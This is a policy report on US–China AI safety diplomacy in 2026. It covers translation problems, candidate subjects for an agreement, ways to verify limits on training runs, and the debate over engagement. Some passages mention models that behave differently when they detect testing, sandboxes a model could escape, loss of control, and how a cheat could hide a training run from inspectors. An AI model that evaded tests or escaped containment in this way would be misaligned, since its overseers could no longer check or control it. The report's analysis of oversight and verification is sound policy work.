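American developers are private companies, and Congress has passed no general law requiring them to test frontier models before release. If Bessent promised that they all would, he would need their consent or some other legal power over them to keep that promise. Chinese companies are mostly private as well, but regulators can stop a service from opening, the Communist Party has branches inside large firms, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. This makes it easier for Beijing to enforce a promise. It also means an American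 company must assume that anything it tells Moonshot could reach the Chinese state. Chinese officials, in turn, may wrongly assume that Washington directs Anthropic or OpenAI in the same way.

Party control doesn't guarantee that Beijing learns of problems. People who report an accident to their superiors risk punishment, which they may avoid by saying nothing. In 2003 Chinese officials hid the extent of the SARS epidemic in the capital for weeks, until the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. China then built a national system for reporting diseases quickly. Yet in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about a new infection. Beijing could warn Washington through an AI incident channel only after similar reports had come from a laboratory, a company and a local government.

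China's law on state secrets gives officials another reason for caution. A revision that took effect in May 2024 extended its protection to "work secrets", information that is not classified but might do harm if it leaked. The category is so vague that a sensible official would say nothing if an American asked about a failed safety test. American companies also have reasons to delay disclosing a failure, such as lawsuits and share prices, but American employees and journalists are more likely than their Chinese counterparts to make it public eventually.

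Turnover of officials has hurt both sides. In 2023 China removed its foreign minister, Qin Gang, and its defence minister, Li Shangfu, after about seven months each. But Wang Yi, who negotiated the first AI talks with Jake Sullivan, is still in charge of foreign policy. The whole US administration changed in January 2025, the earlier channel lapsed, and Bessent's team started again. China therefore entered the 2026 talks knowing more about what had gone wrong in 2024, though Wang's ministry may have to share that knowledge with the trade officials who now conduct the talks.

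### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", which could cause confusion in more than incident notices. An English speaker can call a model safe but not secure if it behaves well but thieves could steal it. A Chinese speaker needs a longer phrase, such as "network *anquan*" for cybersecurity, to make the same distinction.

Chinese officials use *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety", in both senses. In the Chinese text of its protest against the chip rule, the Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of stretching the concept of national *anquan* and promises to defend China's own "sovereignty, *anquan* and development interests". In an article translated by Castillo and Chan, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, calls for a system to manage "AI security risks". The translators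 might well have chosen "safety" if a computer scientist had written the article.

Chinese policy is part of the difficulty. Since 2014 Xi Jinping has promoted a "holistic" idea of national *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". The idea puts the party's hold on power at its centre and includes the economy, culture and technology, so a model that criticises the party is an *anquan* problem, and so is dependence on foreign chips. If the two presidents promised to "jointly prevent AI *anquan* risks", American officials might think they had agreed to stop models from escaping human control. Chinese officials could later quote the same promise against American chatbots that discuss the 1989 killings near Tiananmen Square, or against US restrictions on chip exports.

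The use of the word "safety" is also changing in English. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). American officials may now avoid the word for political reasons, while Chinese officials use it very broadly.

Careful drafting can resolve most of the ambiguity of *anquan*, and no known round of talks has failed because of the word. Chinese has a clear word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), and the September agreement uses "incidents", which is less ambiguous though still undefined. Better wording would not remove the difference in priorities, but if both governments wanted to limit a particular capability, they could describe it without using *anquan*.

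### What eased in 2026

Willingness to talk improved the most. At the start of 2026, Trump's officials had no AI channel to Beijing. By the end of the year they had a standing dialogue, at least on paper, and the presidents had met three times. Chinese officials also became more willing to describe AI as a shared danger. Xie said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that cooperation was increasingly needed. In the payoff table's terms, both governments seem to value an unrestrained race a little less than they did, so they would need less trust in each other to cooperate.

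Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, said before the September summit that a formal agreement might be "near impossible". She thought the presidents needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, and they have since done roughly that. The practical obstacles to contact have eased only partly. The two sides now meet regularly but haven't yet named the technical offices that would do the work.

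The rivalry did not ease, and the technology disputes got worse. Washington extended its controls and formally accused six of China's leading developers of copying. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but said summits would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

American politics may become more difficult early in 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, just as the new Congress begins work, unless the two governments extend it. The licence deadline for data centres that serve Chinese companies follows five weeks later. Speaking about chips, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's administration before the two presidents meet in Miami in December.

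## Which subjects could an agreement cover, and could each side check it?

Despite their rivalry, the two governments could soon start comparing ways to test models and working to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals, because each would gain even if the other did little. A limit on very large training runs would do more to slow the AI race. Satellites could expose some violations, but most of the necessary inspection equipment doesn't exist yet. Neither country could reliably check the other's promises about military software or research on self-improving AI.

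### Four tests for a subject

A subject suits an agreement between two rivals if it does well on four tests. Both sides must want the result for their own reasons (shared interest). Discussing it must not give the other side knowledge that would improve its models or weapons (leakage). Each side needs a way to check whether the other is keeping its word (checking). The promise should be worth keeping even if the other side breaks it (value despite cheating).

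Checking matters much less when keeping a promise benefits a country even if the other side cheats. In the invented payoffs for an AI race, a government that restrained itself alone got 0. If it got 3 instead, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Protecting one's own models from theft has this kind of benefit, because it guards against thieves from anywhere. A cap on training does not, because a country that kept to it alone would fall behind.

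### Two studies of common ground

In 2025, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, in their original languages, to look for shared interests. They adapted the categories of AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, to sort passages about risks and ways of governing AI. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including transparency of algorithms, reliability of systems, use of AI to improve safety, and the need to involve many groups in governance.

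This is good evidence of what officials and companies in both countries are willing to write down, but weaker evidence of what they would accept in an agreement. To keep a promise of transparency, an American company might publish a technical report, while a Chinese company might file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Several of the shared subjects are also rather easy to agree on without a summit, such as the need for AI systems to be reliable.

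*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses how serious the dangers of joint work are in four areas. Such work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or leak other national secrets. A hostile participant might also use it to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

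| Area | Main danger | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A participant hides a backdoor that lets its own country fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident standards | A government bends the standard to favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | The same computers or software help to build stronger models | Share testing software that reveals nothing sensitive |
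| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's abilities also improve the model | Start with less sensitive traits, such as a tendency to state falsehoods |

They concluded that verification and protocols were easier subjects than infrastructure and evaluations, though they didn't advise against any of the four. Work on evaluations can also make models more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" produced much better answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models.

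The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and didn't try to estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The paper is not independent support for the call for verification research that the IDAIS scientists made in Venice seven months earlier, because Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. Some knowledge already flows between the two countries. According to the paper, American researchers have worked with Chinese co-authors more than with those of any other foreign country since 2017.

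### How one country could check another

Inspectors could do anything from reading company reports to attaching instruments to chips. The lightest check is to read what developers publish. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. A rule requiring such reports would therefore change what some developers do, and anyone could see whether they complied. But a report covers only what the developer chose to test and disclose.

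A government learns more by testing models itself. American testers can download many Chinese models and run any test they like. Chinese testers can't do this with the leading American models, because the developers keep the weights private and bar users in China. An exchange would have to give the Chinese testers some supervised access. The American advantage may shrink. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, Beijing is moving towards requiring developers to keep their most capable models closed and limit them to approved users, which would shut out American testers as well as criminals.

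Testing has limits even with full access to a model. Developers update models after release and users discover new abilities, as Singer and colleagues point out, so a test result can soon be out of date. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a laboratory keeps secret.

People who work on a project can reveal what documents and tests miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could use these with relatively little preparation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests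 considering asylum for informants and their families. Such an offer might tempt a few Chinese engineers, but anyone in either country who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk a long prison sentence.

Governments may also hesitate to use their inspection powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

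The other three layers are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work a company declared was what it claimed, and that nobody was doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

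A check using sensors might begin with a company declaring a training run and storing confidential records of it. Inspectors would choose a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a small cluster of computers that both governments had examined. If the results matched, the records would probably be genuine. Power readings would then give an estimate of how much computing the whole data centre did. If the declared run accounted for only 70% of that computing, the company would have to explain the rest.

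Monitoring an AI cluster is difficult because neither government would readily trust a processor from the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recording would provide raw evidence for later checks, but it would not reveal undeclared data centres.

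Most of the technical methods for checking compliance are not ready. Ansari (2026) rated 20 of them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre's owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Nvidia's H100 chips count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

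One design for a tamper-resistant meter would spread 10,000 blocks across a chip. Each block would let the chip work only while it had an unused allowance. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop meters on chips, and 4 more years to put enough of them into use. If the companies started now, a treaty could rely on the meters from about 2032 at the earliest.

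According to *The Closing Window* (2026), two cruder options would remain if neither side trusted the instruments. Each government could show the other everything its chips were doing, which would expose company secrets. Or it could switch the chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm this, which would be convincing but would end the income from the chips.

### A training run big enough to see

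Most schemes for checking an AI treaty focus on large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, explains that researchers don't understand the dangers of AI well enough to write a rule against dangerous models themselves, so inspectors have to use the size of a run as a substitute.

Size also helps inspectors because large runs need large buildings. Take a run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two published proposals. The developer wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and has chips that each deliver 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. It needs

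10²⁷ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 116,000 chips.

At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 230 megawatts, roughly the average use of 190,000 American homes.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. The figure comes from a study in which a computer program examined satellite images and found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, but none of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is only one study, based on open information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

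The same arithmetic for lower limits gives a very different picture.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What a satellite would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 116,000 | 230 MW | A huge site with unmistakable cooling equipment |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 23 MW | A data centre, in most cases |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 2.3 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 0.23 MW | Nothing unusual |

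Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵, and one, a draft treaty by Scher and others, at 10²⁴. The lowest limit is the hardest to check from outside, because a developer could break it with equipment that fits in a few shipping containers. Under the draft treaty, governments would first gather AI chips into monitored sites. This would work only if each country declared its chips honestly or was caught hiding them.

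A cheat could also try to make a large run less visible. Spreading the run of 10²⁷ operations over a year would reduce what it needs to 32,000 chips and 63 megawatts, which is still easy to see. Dividing the run among 24 sites would keep each below 10 megawatts, if the developer could make distant chips work together efficiently. The simplest trick would be to hide the run in a large, known data centre. Satellites can show the cooling equipment but not the calculations, and an observer can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

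Better algorithms will weaken any fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), then in less than five years a 10-megawatt data centre could do the computing for an ability that now takes 10²⁷ operations.

Hidden chips are another worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips have no traceable owner, several times the number needed in the example. They can't rule out a concealed site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them or the machines and memory they require. But inspectors could track Chinese-made chips only if Beijing let them into the factories.

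Breaking a pledge about software or military use wouldn't leave evidence such as a new building or high electricity use. If a navy promised that a person would approve every drone strike, it could later remove the approval step with a software update. An inspector who examined the drone in the morning couldn't be sure how it worked that afternoon.

### Definitions, testing methods and the security of models

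The two countries already share a basic description of the danger. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes its warning about "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They still need a scale of severity and offices that can apply it. According to the Asia Society, China has no agency with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI, and several American agencies are competing to run an incomplete, voluntary process. Agreeing on definitions would reveal almost no sensitive information and require no inspectors. Shared definitions would achieve little by themselves, but rules on incidents or releases can't work without them.

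Singer and colleagues propose starting with ways to test models for extreme risks, because the tests in both countries are new and mostly lack common standards. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested more specific technical exchanges at a Brookings discussion on 6 October 2026, China Daily reported. The two sides could compare how they assess the risk of losing control of a model and how they test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. They could also discuss how to build sandboxes, or closed test environments, that a model can't escape.

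Sandboxes are probably the best of these subjects, because a better sandbox doesn't make a model more capable and an escaped model is a danger to both countries. Methods for bringing out a model's full hacking ability would be among the worst things to share. Neither side could tell whether the other had shared its best ideas, but a laboratory would still benefit from learning one useful test.

By contrast, protecting model weights is very valuable even if the other side cheats, because a company that guards its weights well is safer whatever its rivals do. But each government regards the other's spies as among the most likely thieves, so neither wants to explain its defences. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing only general standards and working on ways for an outsider to confirm that a company protects its weights without seeing them. Rival countries have long cooperated on encryption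 standards in this way while keeping their own systems secret. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced government, so the standards would mainly stop criminals.

### Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals

The two governments' shared interest is strongest in keeping powerful models from non-state actors. In May, Bessent described this as the aim of the planned talks, and Xi has also raised misuse. Neither government can deal with the problem alone, because a group in a third country could use a US or Chinese model.

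In biology, the two governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, as the IDAIS scientists proposed in London. This is one of the few promises that a rival could check cheaply, by placing test orders. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The two governments would have to agree on who could place such orders, since an unannounced test by a foreign agency would look like an attempt to obtain a weapon. They could keep the list of dangerous sequences confidential and compare only how often the screening worked.

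Hacking is a harder subject for an agreement because defenders and attackers need the same information. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software helps everyone if the maker repairs the flaw before anyone exploits it, but spies can use the flaw until then. Chinese rules require companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and the US government keeps some flaws secret for its own use. The two governments could share information about criminal groups' methods and repaired flaws more safely than a list of unrepaired ones.

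Action by one country would still help against both bioterrorism and hacking, though less against hacking. If China screened DNA orders and the United States didn't, a terrorist would have fewer suppliers. If only one country stopped criminals from using its most capable models, they could switch to the other country's.

### Duties before release

In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues for talks on duties before release. A notice sent through the incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks prevention is the logical next subject. He says the main obstacle is an idea that has become policy in the United States.

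In practice, the two governments are closer than this suggests. China already reviews models before release. American officials have used export controls to decide which models are open to the public and which are limited to approved users, according to Tech Policy Press. So both governments already delay or restrict some models, partly because each fears that people in the other country will use them for attacks.

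*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* notes that China's review of AI models before release is closely tied to political control of information, while the American proposals are about national security, hacking and safety. An agreement that simply endorsed "review before release" would therefore seem to give American approval to Chinese censorship. The two governments could avoid this by naming a few abilities that every developer must test for, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

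Each side could partly check such a duty by reading the published results and repeating some of the tests on models it can obtain. It would be harder to check that a company had done the tests before release or had withheld a dangerous version. A country that enforced the duty alone would protect its own users but delay its companies by days or weeks. That is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a large training run, so this is the most promising subject that would bind companies.

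### Limits on weapons, training and self-improvement

Limits on military AI do badly on almost every test, although both countries want to avoid an accidental war. The software leaves no trace, a serious inspection would expose weapons, and a navy that slowed its defences when the other did not might lose ships. The pledge on nuclear decisions is an exception. It needs little checking because neither country wanted to break it.

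A limit on the largest training runs is easier to check, but a country that observed it alone could fall behind. A limit on research into better AI would be much harder to enforce. According to a study that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips, which fit into one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

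Scher lists 28 ways to monitor such research anyway, from whistleblowing to automatic review of a company's code. For example, a small secret team would need a large data centre to make full use of its discovery, so inspectors at known data centres could review each training run for unfamiliar methods and stop the team from using its discovery there. Scher also guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

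A ban would be harder to check if AI did the research itself. Thousands or tens of thousands of people can now advance frontier AI, and inspectors could interview many of them. Once models can do most of the work, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the model. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

### Technical exchange or a treaty?

Most speakers at the Brookings discussion wanted to start small. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time. They would not first have to negotiate what each side must disclose. In May he had also asked for non-binding safety guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The governments have since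 agreed on a channel but have not published any guidelines.

Sheehan said the best near-term result might be less than cooperation but better than unbridled competition. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that in earlier work he called the right approach "parallel". Each side would explain how it identifies and reduces a risk, and neither would make its safety measures depend on a concession from the other. This avoids the trade of chips for safety that troubled earlier talks. It also rules out any limit that a country would accept only if its rival did too.

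James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework because the two countries perceive the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Lewis is right about the data, since arms control negotiators could count missiles, but there is no agreed unit for dangerous AI. Training runs can be measured, however, so his objection applies less to a limit on them.

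Supporters of a binding treaty see the danger differently. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which believes that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The draft treaty he helped write would place chips under monitoring and ban research that advances frontier AI until developers can proceed safely. On this view, exchanging testing methods is far too little. The four tests favour modest measures, because a measure that keeps its value when the other side cheats often restrains hardly anybody. The tests also barely account for how much a successful agreement would be worth, and someone who puts a high enough value on preventing a catastrophe should accept a larger risk of cheating.

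Others want to discuss a slowdown without committing to a halt. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development, shared research and how to define urgent safety concerns. That month OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns until companies had "shared safety bars", according to the column in Jewish World Review. Anthropic had said in June that slowing down would probably be good but that any pause would be extremely hard to enforce.

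Joint research on verification, like that done by American and Soviet experts during the Cold War, could appeal to both camps because any limit would require it, but it doesn't commit anyone to one. Baker and colleagues argue that this work has to begin before a crisis, so that tested tools are available if leaders suddenly want an agreement. For the next year or two, the Asia Society expects a layered process instead of a single arms control treaty. That is the more likely course even if both presidents come to favour a limit, because so little of the verification equipment exists.

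### The subjects compared

The ratings below are rough judgements and assume the inspection methods available in late 2026.

| Subject | Shared interest | Leakage | Checking | Value despite cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common risk definitions | High | Very low | Hardly needed | Some, mostly as a basis for other rules |
| Exchange of testing methods | High | Low for sandboxes, high for hacking tests | Weak, but not very important | Good |
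| Research on verification | Moderate | Low if both sides work in the open | Good, since others can examine the tools | Good |
| Security of model weights | Moderate | High if anyone discusses real defences | Weak | Very good |
| Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals | Very high | Low in DNA screening, high for open software flaws | Good for DNA orders, weak for hacking | Good for DNA orders, moderate for hacking |
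| Duties before release | Moderate | Low if results leave out dangerous details | Partial | Moderate |
| Limits on military AI | Low, except on nuclear decisions | High | Almost none | Poor |
| Limits on very large training runs | Low at present | Moderate, because inspectors enter data centres | Good for finding large sites, weak for seeing what they do | Poor |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | Low at present | High | Very weak | Poor |

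## Is engaging China on AI safety prudent or naive?

Hardly anyone prominent in this dispute wants the two governments to stop talking. The best-known American sceptic, Chris McGuire, favours a narrow dialogue, and most advocates of engagement refuse to trade chips for safety promises. They disagree about what Beijing wants from the talks, what Washington should do alongside them, and whether China keeps its word. The best evidence on the last point is China's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking. By American accounts, China mostly kept it for a year or two and then broke it. On that record, talks are prudent when they cover subjects on which a broken promise would do little harm. It would be naive for either country to slow its AI development in return for a promise that nobody could check.

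### The case for talking

The most modest argument for engagement rests on American self-interest. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making the race safer, even if it doesn't trust China, share frontier models with it or slow its own development. Scott Bessent takes much the same position. In his November speech in New York, he defended the new dialogue and added that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about how the two countries differ, The Straits Times reported.

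Former US officials made a similar case at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Chow, they thought a new round of talks would serve American security even if it was only dialogue for its own sake. Jeannette Chu valued talks for what they reveal about China's plans and called them "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She is a former export control attaché, so she is unlikely to want talks as a way to loosen the controls.

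*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) gives the most detailed Chinese argument for engagement. Xiao Qian's main worry is that a false warning or an AI system's unplanned intrusion could look like an attack, and a government that distrusts the other may have too little time to find out what happened. She therefore sees distrust as a reason to talk. She also faults Beijing for not publishing an agenda, which has let Americans choose most of the topics. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while only governments can manage a crisis. She would start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

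Talks might also spread good safety practice. Singer points out that criminals can misuse a model anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen, so Americans gain if Chinese developers test their models better. He cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, said their results were similar to Anthropic's. Experts in both countries have now done this kind of work, which wasn't obviously true in 2024.

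The weakest part of the case for engagement is the claim that talks have few downsides. Friendly meetings can give false comfort, as they did when American scientists missed the Soviet germ weapons programme. A government can also point to a dialogue when critics at home ask for stricter rules. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither side agreed in September to slow anything down, and that Trump said after the summit that he still intended to outpace China.

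### What American sceptics expect from Beijing

McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing worries much more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He thinks it therefore treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, as it did in Geneva. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which led to the first US–Soviet agreements within nine months. He concludes that Beijing would refuse any limit that kept it from catching up, that nobody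 could verify such a limit, and that China would probably break it.

McGuire proposes combining narrow talks with "maximum pressure". Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, he estimated that the United States led China in AI by eight months and thought much tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He argued that China would then be worried enough about American AI to bargain, and would keep an agreement for fear that Washington would catch it cheating.

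The Cold War only partly supports this. The hotline and the test ban date from 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. But the two countries didn't limit their missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country with a two-year lead in AI might also see little reason to accept even the "modest constraints" that McGuire expects China to ask for.

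Other sceptics suspect that Beijing wants status more than technology. According to *MAD problem*, Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, thinks China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". American diplomats complain in the same article that China manipulates dialogue for political gain. They cite the climate talks, which China ended in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. That is a fair example, though China agreed to resume the talks about three months later. The article also says that the Chinese delegation in Geneva refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its export controls, which is hard to reconcile with both governments' summaries of the meeting.

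Official documents can't settle whether Fedasiuk is right, because a government would publish much the same frameworks whether it was worried or only wanted to seem so. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Chinese developers win users abroad by releasing their models' weights, so if Beijing does make them keep their most capable models closed, it will be giving up a valuable advantage for the sake of safety, or at least of control.

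### What Chinese sceptics expect from Washington

Many Chinese commentators think American officials use safety talk to keep China behind. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who predicted in July that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no relief from chip restrictions. He thought Trump wanted an easy political gain before the midterm elections and that containment would become more obvious afterward. He also expected Washington to push for global rules that would hold other countries back permanently. A Global Times commentary the same month argued that the United States no longer expected to defeat China and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Jewish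 World Review.

Chen's forecasts have been mostly accurate. The September agreement contained no limits and no concession on chips, and the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips 13 days after the elections. He was wrong about global rules, since Trump used the Asia-Pacific summit to oppose them. The chip rule also doesn't prove his account of American motives, because Washington would have issued the same rule if it had only wanted to close a gap in its existing controls.

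McGuire's essay supports Chinese suspicions better than anything Chen mentions, because it proposes safety talks alongside a campaign to widen the American lead as much as possible. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that McGuire told Politico this lead would let Washington choose the AI rules it prefers and then push China to adopt them. He has left government, but a Chinese official who read this would have good grounds for caution.

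Some Chinese experts accept talks under certain conditions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocity, a short list of high-risk subjects and a place for developing countries. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or technology reviews that Washington defines alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, likewise finds that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. An exchange of testing methods could meet these conditions, but one-sided American inspection of Chinese models could not.

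### Does talking help the other side build better AI?

Delegates could accidentally reveal sensitive information or deliberately share a safety method that also makes models more capable. There is no public sign that either has happened at an official US–China meeting on AI. But the two governments have held only the Geneva meeting and the exchange in New York, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is low.

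Meetings are a slow way to acquire technology. McGuire's list of Chinese methods consists of chip smuggling, distillation and unnamed "other strategies". The companies accused of distillation can learn more from millions of model answers than any delegation could by asking questions. Meetings are more useful for learning what a model's answers don't reveal, such as which dangerous behaviours American testers still can't detect, and this is the information most worth guarding.

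Safety methods are a more serious worry. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. The method soon helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Developers can also use it to train a model to refuse political questions. OpenAI published the method, but a delegation that privately explained an unpublished one of similar value would give away a large advantage.

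Most subjects suggested for the AI Dialogue, such as incident scales and closed test environments, carry less risk. Even a leak might have some benefit, since a method that makes Chinese models more reliable would also protect Americans from accidents those models cause.

### Do talks weaken export controls?

Domino Theory describes experts as split over whether safety talks require tighter or looser controls. Anthropic argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group replied that Anthropic didn't explain how safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact, a trade that McGuire and Singer both reject. Mallaby calls the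 controls "an act of aggression" and says they failed to stop China from building powerful AI.

The timing of US decisions gives little support to the fear that AI talks themselves weaken export controls. In December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima statement, the Biden administration added 140 entities to its trade blacklist and restricted sales of advanced memory chips. The Trump administration approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, four months before it agreed to any AI talks. It tightened the rules in November, after the AI Dialogue had been established.

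The wish to keep summits calm, which helped to spare DeepSeek from the blacklist, has probably had more effect, but it would exist even if AI were not on the agenda. Sceptics could answer that a standing dialogue creates more meetings that governments want to keep calm. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. If they met every three months and paused such measures for a month before each session, Washington could not impose new ones for a third of the year.

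### Does China keep its agreements?

The 2015 agreement on hacking is a useful test because both presidents made the promise publicly, and private companies could look for violations. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of stealing from companies for years. US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014. By the summer of 2015 the Obama administration seemed ready to impose sanctions, which would have overshadowed Xi's visit to Washington. Beijing sent a senior party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September Obama and Xi said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.

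The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Segal and Laskai point out in *A New Old Threat* that it might not cover attacks on defence contractors or makers of technology with military and civilian uses either, because a government could say it was acting for national security.

FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reviewed its records to see whether the hacking had changed. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations and 80 elsewhere. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell steeply.

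| Period | Active break-ins per month |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| From autumn 2015, after the agreement | Fewer than 10 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

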